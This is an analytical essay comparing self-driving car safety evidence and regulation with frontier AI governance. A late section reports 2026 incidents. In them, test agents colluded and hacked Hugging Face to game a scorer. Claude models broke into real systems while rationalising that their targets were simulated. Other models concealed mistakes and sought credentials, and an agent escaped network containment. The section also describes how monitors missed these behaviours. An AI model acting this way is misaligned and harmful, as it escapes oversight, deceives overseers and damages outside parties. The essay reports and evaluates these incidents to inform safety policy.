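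With no events in 380,000 miles, the upper bound is 7.9 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so Tesla's taxis could have more than twice the human rate of injury crashes and still have this record. An average human driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 29% of the time. The record is also consistent with a car as safe as Waymo's. The calculation assumes that "notable" includes every injury, which Tesla has not established.

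Miles driven with a Tesla employee aboard can't make up for the shortage of unsupervised miles, because combining the two would give a crash rate that described neither kind of driving.

Tesla has far more data for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and says that Teslas using it have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas. Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes some of the difference between new cars and old ones, but drivers may still use the system mostly where driving is easier.

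A difference in driving conditions could greatly distort the comparison, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a driver has one crash per million miles in easy conditions and four in difficult ones, and the system doesn't change either rate. If 80% of the miles with the system on are easy, the crash rate with it on is 1.6 per million miles. If only 40% of the manual miles are easy, the manual rate is 2.8. Comparing the two rates would suggest that the system prevents 43% of crashes, even though it prevents none.

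Differences of this size are realistic. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. Tesla's system may well prevent some crashes, but the published percentages can't establish how many, because nobody outside Tesla knows how the conditions differ between its two groups.

### Whether waiting costs lives

In 2017, the year after its study of test miles, RAND published the best-known version of the argument that delaying self-driving cars leads to more deaths. According to Waymo's summary, RAND compared deploying cars only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier deployment could prevent more harm.

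A simplified example, not RAND's own model, shows the reasoning. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If cars with a 10% lower death rate took over a tenth of all driving, they would save about 366 lives a year. Waiting five years for a better car would mean about 1,800 more deaths.

If the better car halved the death rate and also took over a tenth of driving, it would save about 1,830 lives a year. Waiting would then catch up within 15 months of the better car's release and stay ahead if the early cars never improved, but early release would always be ahead if they improved just as fast. The case for early release therefore depends on the early cars getting better. Remote updates make this plausible, but Waymo's repeated recalls show that experience on the road doesn't always lead to a lasting fix.

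The argument also depends on knowing that the early cars are safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would need to drive about 50 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need about 250 years to drive that far. If a company believed its cars were 10% safer but they were actually 10% more dangerous, they would cause as many additional deaths as the company had hoped to prevent.

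If a car is only 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in miles driven cancels the benefit. Robotaxis add miles when they drive empty, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is far safer than driving. Extra miles matter much less for a car with 80% fewer crashes per mile, which would have to drive five miles for every human mile it replaced to cause as many crashes.

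A wave of deaths from barely adequate self-driving cars could also damage public confidence and delay the good ones. A fatal crash helped end Uber's programme, and an incident in which a car dragged a pedestrian helped end Cruise's. But Kalra and Paddock warn that demanding too much proof can needlessly prolong the dangers of human driving. They recommend pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

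The argument from delay seems to be a strong reason to let a company expand once it has a good measured safety record, as Waymo now does on city streets. It seems to only weakly support releasing a car based on a forecast, because the claimed benefit then depends on a safety advantage that nobody has measured yet.

### Few injuries and repeated violations

Waymo's cars have a low injury rate, but they also kept driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Streetsblog correctly objects that crash statistics leave out such behaviour, along with blocking emergency vehicles.

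Most violations hurt nobody. If one in a thousand illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, a fleet that made 200 such passes a year would cause an average of 0.2 injuries a year. Waymo's fleet has roughly 135 injury crashes a year at its recent mileage, so their effect on the total would be too small to detect.

Large safety gains elsewhere make a specific failing even harder to see in the overall crash rate. Nearly half of the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes comes from fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where its cars had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. A car that reliably stops at red lights and never has a drunk driver can often break one particular law and still have a low overall crash rate.

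Other people also prevent some of the harm, for example when a child waits or a construction worker steps back. The crash reports leave out these cases because there was no collision. The freeway cases also happened on a type of road that the comparison with human drivers doesn't include.

The average crash rate is the right measure for deciding whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries. But a low average doesn't justify leaving a known fault unrepaired, since passengers and children at a bus stop don't benefit from leaving it in place. To decide whether a fault needs repair, regulators need a rate such as violations per stopped school bus, which neither Waymo's data page nor the Standing General Order provides.

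## Arguments for and against applying the lessons to frontier AI

Engineers, lawyers and commentators have used the record of self-driving cars to argue about how to govern AI in general. Most of them want AI labs to be more careful, and their argument usually runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-driving companies that took more precautions did better.
2. They did better because of those precautions.
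3. Frontier AI is similar enough to self-driving cars for the same precautions to work.
4. Frontier AI labs should therefore adopt them.

The records of Waymo, Cruise and Uber ATG broadly support the first claim. It is much less clear that the precautions caused the difference, or that frontier AI is similar enough to self-driving cars for the lessons to apply.

### Who has made the comparison

Missy Cummings made one of the most direct comparisons in IEEE Spectrum in July 2023. She argued that the AI that steers cars and the AI that writes text both use statistics to guess what comes next, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. Her example was phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. She wrote that automation had moved human error from the driver to the programmer, where it stays hidden until something goes wrong. She wanted regulators to set operating boundaries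 for AI systems and issue permits, but she opposed a ban or a pause. Language models have improved greatly since then, which weakens her claim that they can't cope with uncertainty, but the case for operating boundaries doesn't depend on that claim.

Steven Shladover, an engineer who has studied automated transport for decades, is more cautious about the comparison. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he calls for regulators to approve a safety case before companies deploy driverless cars, and for the companies to report near misses and run audited safety management systems. He thinks driving differs fundamentally from what language models do, because a driving fault endangers everyone on the road. American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 3.6 million hours, and he considers that standard extremely difficult for complex software to meet. His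 reasoning extends to a language model only when people use it for something comparably dangerous.

In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Philip Koopman says the lessons apply far beyond robotaxis, mainly to "embodied AI", or machine learning in physical machines such as robots and medical devices. *Embodied AI* (2025) notes that such systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual ones. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports that Koopman complained at a trade conference in June 2026 of a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" and said many AI developers don't know what safety assurance involves.

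Koopman argues in *Embodied AI Safety* that safety should mean satisfying many separate constraints instead of minimising a single risk figure. Waymo's record illustrates why, since its cars have a low injury rate but have repeatedly committed school-bus violations. A medical model could likewise have a low average error rate and still fail badly for one group of patients.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes to criticise AI researchers for classifying accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Both products were in effect being tested in public, so everyone should have expected the software to fail. It mattered more that nobody made sure the human backup worked. The paper overstates its case when it gives Uber's safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, since the NTSB listed the operator's inattention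 first.

A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and it failed to adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. The project closed before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients. The failure came from training the system on a substitute for the conditions in which people would use it, and had little to do with speed. Car companies run the same risk when they rely on simulation.

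Other writers treat Waymo as proof that patience is good business. In a January 2024 column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Bloomberg's Dave Lee told AI companies that "a little caution can pay off" and called Waymo's plan to take driverless cars onto Phoenix freeways a fair reward for its care. Waymo has since had to withdraw from freeways, and FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* counts it among the companies that "move fast and break things" because of the school bus incidents in Austin.

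### The opposite lesson

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who blame delay for road deaths in an R Street Institute article, apply the same argument to AI. They count more than 1,500 pending AI proposals across the United States and expect many to impose costly and contradictory duties. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

Their argument assumes that self-driving cars were already safer than human drivers when Congress debated the subject in 2017. They say the evidence for this was clear, but it wasn't, because Kalra and Paddock estimated that proof would take hundreds of millions of miles and even Waymo had driven only a few million. The evidence is much better now, though people still dispute it. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* cites 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220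 million Waymo miles. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says we don't know whether they are safer. Noema is right about Waymo's injury record on city streets, but Zipper is right that we don't know about deaths or about most other companies.

Frazier and Thierer also assume that rules held the industry back. Koopman told Congress that existing regulations placed no meaningful limits on developing the technology, and that companies had significant incentives to cut corners (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Driverless services took a long time to arrive even in Arizona and Texas, where the rules were permissive, which supports his claim about regulation.

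Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the further objection that a drug company can't avoid clinical trial rules by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Trial patients have also agreed to take part, which pedestrians have not. Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling.

The argument from delay applies best to particular uses of AI. If a hospital has good evidence that a model misses fewer tumours than its radiologists, it can estimate how many more tumours will be missed for each month it delays using the model. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI development as a whole, because there is no single human activity to compare it with. Frazier and Thierer have a stronger point about conflicting state laws. California can regulate cars on its own roads without affecting Texas, but a lab usually offers the same model everywhere, so one state's rules may in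 practice bind the whole country.

### Whether caution made Waymo succeed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and find that the safer companies had more success in the market. "We think that these correlations are causal," they write. They argue that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and that poor safety also contributed to Uber's failure.

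Four companies are too few to establish that safety contributes to success. If it had no effect, the safest of the four would still be the most successful one time in four. Observers also formed their opinion of Waymo's culture partly after the company had taken the lead. And the comparison leaves out careful companies that failed quietly. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022 without a scandal like Uber's or Cruise's.

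The main rival explanation for Waymo's success is patient funding. Waymo took 11 years to open a driverless service to the general public. Lee reports that investors complained about the pace, but Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, was able to ignore them. A company that doesn't need revenue soon can delay a launch, fit expensive sensors and keep its engineers, so patient funding could explain both Waymo's caution and its success. If so, a lab that copied the caution without the funding might lose to a faster rival. Money alone isn't enough, since Cruise failed even though General Motors spent more than $10 billion on it, but General Motors was less patient than Alphabet.

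The record better supports the narrower claim that a serious failure can ruin a company when someone has the power to stop its operations. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and Cruise lost its driverless permits. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves credit the threat of losing a licence with restraining companies. An AI lab that doesn't need a licence has less reason to expect that caution will benefit it.

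### How the two technologies differ

Engineers traditionally assess a product in the setting where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it must not press too hard on a frail person, while in a factory, the most important precaution may be switching off its autonomy before maintenance. Frontier labs mostly assess what a model can do, with less attention to where people will use it.

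| | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Specified roads, speeds and weather | Almost any task a user can describe |
| Measure of exposure | Miles driven | No agreed unit |
| Typical harm | A visible crash | Often delayed, diffuse or hard to trace |
| Shared failures | Usually a few cars, sometimes much of a fleet | Potentially every product built on the model |
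| Deliberate misuse | A minor concern so far | A central concern |
| Withdrawal | Grounding or a remote update | Quick for a hosted model, impossible for released weights |

**Conditions of use.** A self-driving car's operational design domain (ODD) makes testing manageable by limiting the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs adopt the safety case from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and self-driving cars, but accepts that nobody can check every risk scenario for a model with open-ended uses. It suggests that labs may have to write safety cases for specific applications. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly proposes an ODD and a risk assessment for each intended use. A hospital could, for instance, restrict a model to adult patients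 and a list of common complaints. The restriction has to be enforceable, though, and it may be harder for software to recognise an unsuitable medical question than an unmapped road. Stating a limit only in the terms of use would not enforce it, just as the warnings in Tesla's manual did not stop the driver in the Williston crash from using Autopilot on an unsuitable road.

**Exposure.** A lab can count conversations, but a thousand requests for recipes provide no evidence about how a model handles questions about drug doses. Even a perfect measure of exposure wouldn't help with catastrophic risks. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target of less than a one in 10 million chance per year that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the statistical rule used for road deaths, a lab would need 30 million years without such an event to show that its model meets the target.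 Early safety cases will therefore probably argue that a model isn't capable enough to do such harm, and this argument will fail as models improve.

**Visibility.** Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the products cause. A crash damages a company's reputation at once, but tracing a harm to a recommendation algorithm may take years or never happen. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Koopman (2025) includes harmful content and misinformation among his safety concerns, and neither produces a record like a police crash report.

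**Shared failures.** Cummings describes 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection and blocked traffic together. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much worse case, in which an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device destroys the data on all of them. Shared failures also make a good safety record less informative. Suppose 1,000 systems each fail on one day in 1,000 on average. If they fail independently, engineers will soon notice, because there will be about one failure a day. If they always fail on the same day, there is a 74% chance of seeing no failures in the first 300 days.

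**Misuse.** Carmakers generally assume that the driver wants to avoid a crash, and ISO 26262 lowers a hazard's rating when the driver can help prevent harm. A user who misuses a model is the source of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. That is sensible for fraud but works less well for harms that are hard to stop once someone has the necessary knowledge.

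Buhl and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may strategically change their behaviour to pass evaluations, which would make good test results weak evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Self-driving cars do little to settle this disagreement. Their software has failed in situations that testers missed, but no major investigation found that it had behaved well in order to pass a test.

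### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about independent safety staff applies to AI labs almost unchanged, because such staff address an organisational problem. At Uber ATG, the head of operations was also the safety manager. A lab whose product team judges its own release has the same conflict of interest. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of a company write, review and stress-test a safety case. McDermid and colleagues note that in traditional engineering, reviewers are generally more independent when the potential harm is greater. This is an argument for using reviewers from outside the company for the most capable models.

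Redundancy can be applied to frontier AI with changes. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A lab can add a second model to check the first, but the two may miss the same requests. If each misses 1% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, both will miss about one request in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as the same gap in training data, both will miss about 11 in 10,000. Attackers make this worse by searching for requests that defeat both. McDermid and colleagues suggest assessing AI guardrails with established methods for analyzing failures that have a common cause.

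Staged release works for hosted models, and it can expose rare faults sooner than it does for cars. At Waymo's recent pace, 1% of its fleet would take about five years to encounter a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles. If a model handled 100 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about once a day in 1% of its traffic, though someone would still have to recognise it. A small release offers less protection against misuse, because one capable attacker among the first users may be enough to cause harm. Labs can also expand a model's permissions in stages, for example by letting it draft payments before it can send them. Staged release fails once a lab publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, because the lab can no longer withdraw the model.

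The lesson of full disclosure also applies to AI labs, except for details that would help attackers, which a lab should give to regulators confidentially. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) gives a reason to share incidents with competitors as well. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over with the barrier still hooked to it, scraping five parked vehicles. Cruise had made a similar mistake by continuing to drive after a collision, and the industry had not learned from it. Disclosure also helps outsiders judge what they can't test. Bryant Walker Smith told the US Senate that the best proxy for the safety of these vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies (Stanford CIS, 2026). Trustworthiness matters even more for judging AI labs, because their products have no equivalent of a crash rate per mile.

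Frontier AI labs can also apply the lesson of monitoring the people who supervise AI, but they need a different method. A camera can check whether a driver is watching the road, but it can't tell whether a doctor reading a model's recommendation is thinking about it before approving it. A hospital could instead insert known errors and measure how many the doctor catches. Some AI agents also act faster than anyone can follow, so a person should have to approve irreversible actions beforehand. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that developers of physical AI have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. Developers of an agent that deletes records have to do so too. These measures don't stop a supervisor who deliberately misuses the AI.

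Permits carry over to specific high-stakes uses of AI, but only partly to general models. California could demand evidence from robotaxi companies because driverless cars in most places started from "a baseline of illegality" (Inbox.lv, *Why Waymo's London Launch Matters*). General-purpose models started out legal, and people already use them for many purposes. A regulator could still require approval before a model prescribes drugs or controls a power station, and could set conditions on its use, as it does for a driverless car.

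Requiring users to get permits would do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon, since that person would not apply for one. Preventing that requires checking the model itself before release. The check would also have to cover major updates, which aren't on California's list of changes that need new approval even for self-driving cars. If the developer then publishes the weights, revoking its permit won't remove copies that others have already downloaded.

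## How frontier AI labs have behaved on the same measures

Frontier AI labs had a series of accidents in 2026, so their record can be compared with the car companies'. The labs have no crash rates, but there are incident reports, written safety procedures, outside reviews and lawsuits. Most of the evidence about the incidents comes from the labs themselves, just as Waymo's recall timelines come from Waymo.

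### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs as it goes. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

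OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not used such a check.

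OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage of the shared service, and a security investigation began the next day. Some agents had already gained administrator access to the service and used it to leave one another messages. OpenAI worked on the flaw that gave them this access, switched to a clean copy of the service on 6 July and approved new tests on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the restart, because ordinary permissions still allowed it.

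Philip Koopman accused Waymo of trying quick fixes, carrying on and then having more incidents. The same criticism applies to OpenAI, perhaps more strongly, because it could have postponed a hacking test with little disruption to anyone outside the company, while Waymo had passengers who relied on its service.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. In each, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. A third stopped after identifying its target as real, although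 Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

Both labs tested their models without the filters that block hacking in their released products, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. This was a reasonable way to run the test, and Uber also had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic brakes. But it left isolation as the main safeguard, and isolation failed. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

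Other organisations had similar incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a Meta model hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation alone will not prevent every such incident.

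The published accounts mention no physical injuries. In that respect, the incidents are more like Waymo's cars entering closed freeway lanes than Uber's fatal crash. As with Waymo, the lack of reported injuries is weak reassurance.

### Finding and disclosing incidents

The labs have been much more open than Cruise, which left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its first reports to federal regulators. Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it said they were closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, correcting a flattering account of its own product more plainly than most of the car companies have. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 continued much as before and stopped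 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Finding the incidents took much longer. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering records for METR. Its first search had missed a set of test runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Someone usually sees a car crash and calls the police, but a company may not notice a break-in to its computer systems, so the lab's own monitoring matters more.

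OpenAI also disclosed some problems long after they happened. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company announced the six on 16 September, and that the earliest dated from the previous October. Its models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials without permission and uploaded files to public websites. OpenAI now promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, may take longer.

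NHTSA gives companies five days to report a serious crash, even if they have not finished investigating it. OpenAI's deadlines are weakest for incidents that affect outsiders, which are often the most serious, and the company decides which deadline applies. Still, OpenAI adopted these deadlines voluntarily, when the industry had no common standard.

In September the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had not confirmed the allegation, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

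### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Uber had made a similar mistake when it filmed its safety operators but rarely checked the footage. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

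Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework already required a pause once a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level. A written safety policy is better evidence once a company has followed it to its own disadvantage.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. These times come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures.

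The detection was fast, but the response was slow. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this was a top-priority alert, they took about five times as long. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI has since introduced a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

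OpenAI dates its second pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt seems to have begun later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause other work on its most capable models. Condon places that decision around 25 September, so some other runs may have continued for about five days after the escape. Uber stopped all its road testing the day after the Tempe crash, although a death is a much stronger reason to stop than a question to a chatbot. Cruise kept its driverless cars running for three weeks.

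Anthropic didn't announce a similar pause. It argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was overconfident, because Anthropic discovered its fourth incident the same month. It later found that new monitors that review the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

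### Safety cases and release reviews

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".

The escape on 20 September tested an early version, OpenAI's safety case for the run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was correct. The safety case didn't prevent the escape, but it made clear which part of the argument needed repair.

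OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave safely. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞.

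OpenAI's process resembles Waymo's, in which a Safety Board reviews each release and limits where the cars may go. OpenAI's safety advisory group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees those decisions. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release. But no public authority has to approve any step, and the company can change the process when it likes.

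Most of these incidents happened before public release, the stage that many proposals for regulating AI focus on. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during routine pre-release tests. California's permits for testing self-driving cars are a better precedent than its deployment permits because they apply while a company is still developing its product.

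### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. It was more financially independent than Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise paid to investigate Cruise's conduct.

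In other respects METR was far more restricted. OpenAI chose the period METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's remit excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. METR had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It noticed no lies in their analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them. METR acknowledged that while drafting the report, it had considered that a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation to investigate a crash, so it has less reason to worry about this.

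METR has called for deeper inquiries in which independent researchers would establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees who may share confidential information. If Anthropic keeps to those terms, the access will be considerably better than what OpenAI gave.

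METR also reviews what labs say about their risks before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims about its models, with evidence and limitations, much as a safety case does. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They also came to suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public evidence suggested.

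Anthropic could have vetoed this review. METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusions changed. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the quality of its argument and could not inspect the safeguards.

METR had access to extensive internal data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. In an earlier review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

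Anthropic deserves credit for allowing these criticisms to appear. Waymo's safety case, by comparison, went only to internal reviewers. But the DMV can refuse a permit over an inadequate safety case, while METR can only publish its opinion.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

Most of the incidents above happened in laboratories. The closest parallel to removing a safety operator is a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Nolla isn't a frontier lab, but the pilot is a useful example of how a state can introduce AI into medicine. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision loosens:

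| Patients | What the physician does | Closest equivalent in self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | A safety operator who can prevent a mistake |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Engineers who study each trip after it ends |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Monitoring of a driverless fleet |

After the hundredth patient, the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Utah also in effect limited the system's operational design domain by allowing it to choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

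By the statistical rule used earlier for road deaths, 100 patients without a serious mistake would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious mistakes was below about 3%. After 500 such patients, the limit would be about 0.6%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and reversible, but it would be a poor basis for letting an AI start patients on heart drugs.

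Later checks may also miss rare errors. If one prescription in 200 were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the sample would contain an error about once every ten weeks. As with driving software, a major update would make the earlier results less relevant.

Utah's plan compares well with Uber's decision to drop the second person from its test cars, because Utah set the stages in advance and kept some supervision at each one. Its physicians could still become complacent, especially after approving dozens of correct prescriptions.

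### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

People can also ask a general-purpose chatbot about their health without any such programme. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

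OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has ruled on the states' allegations. The number of suits is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT harms people, just as a count of Tesla investigations can't establish a crash rate. A fair estimate would also have to include people who saw a doctor or decided against hurting themselves because of ChatGPT.

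Nolla and ChatGPT are regulated differently, much as Waymo and Tesla are in California. A company needs permission if its system will act without a professional, but mostly does not if the user makes the final decision. Tesla's drivers at least have a licence and can see the road. A frightened patient or a suicidal teenager may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's answer is wrong, so the user is an even weaker safeguard than an inattentive driver.

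### New reporting and audit laws

American states have begun to impose some of the duties that car companies already have:

| State | Law | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
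| Illinois | SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). That is a small sum for such companies, but Cruise's fines were also small, and losing its permits harmed it far more. Illinois is the first state to require the audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the auditors can examine safeguards as well as documents, they could go further than METR's October review.

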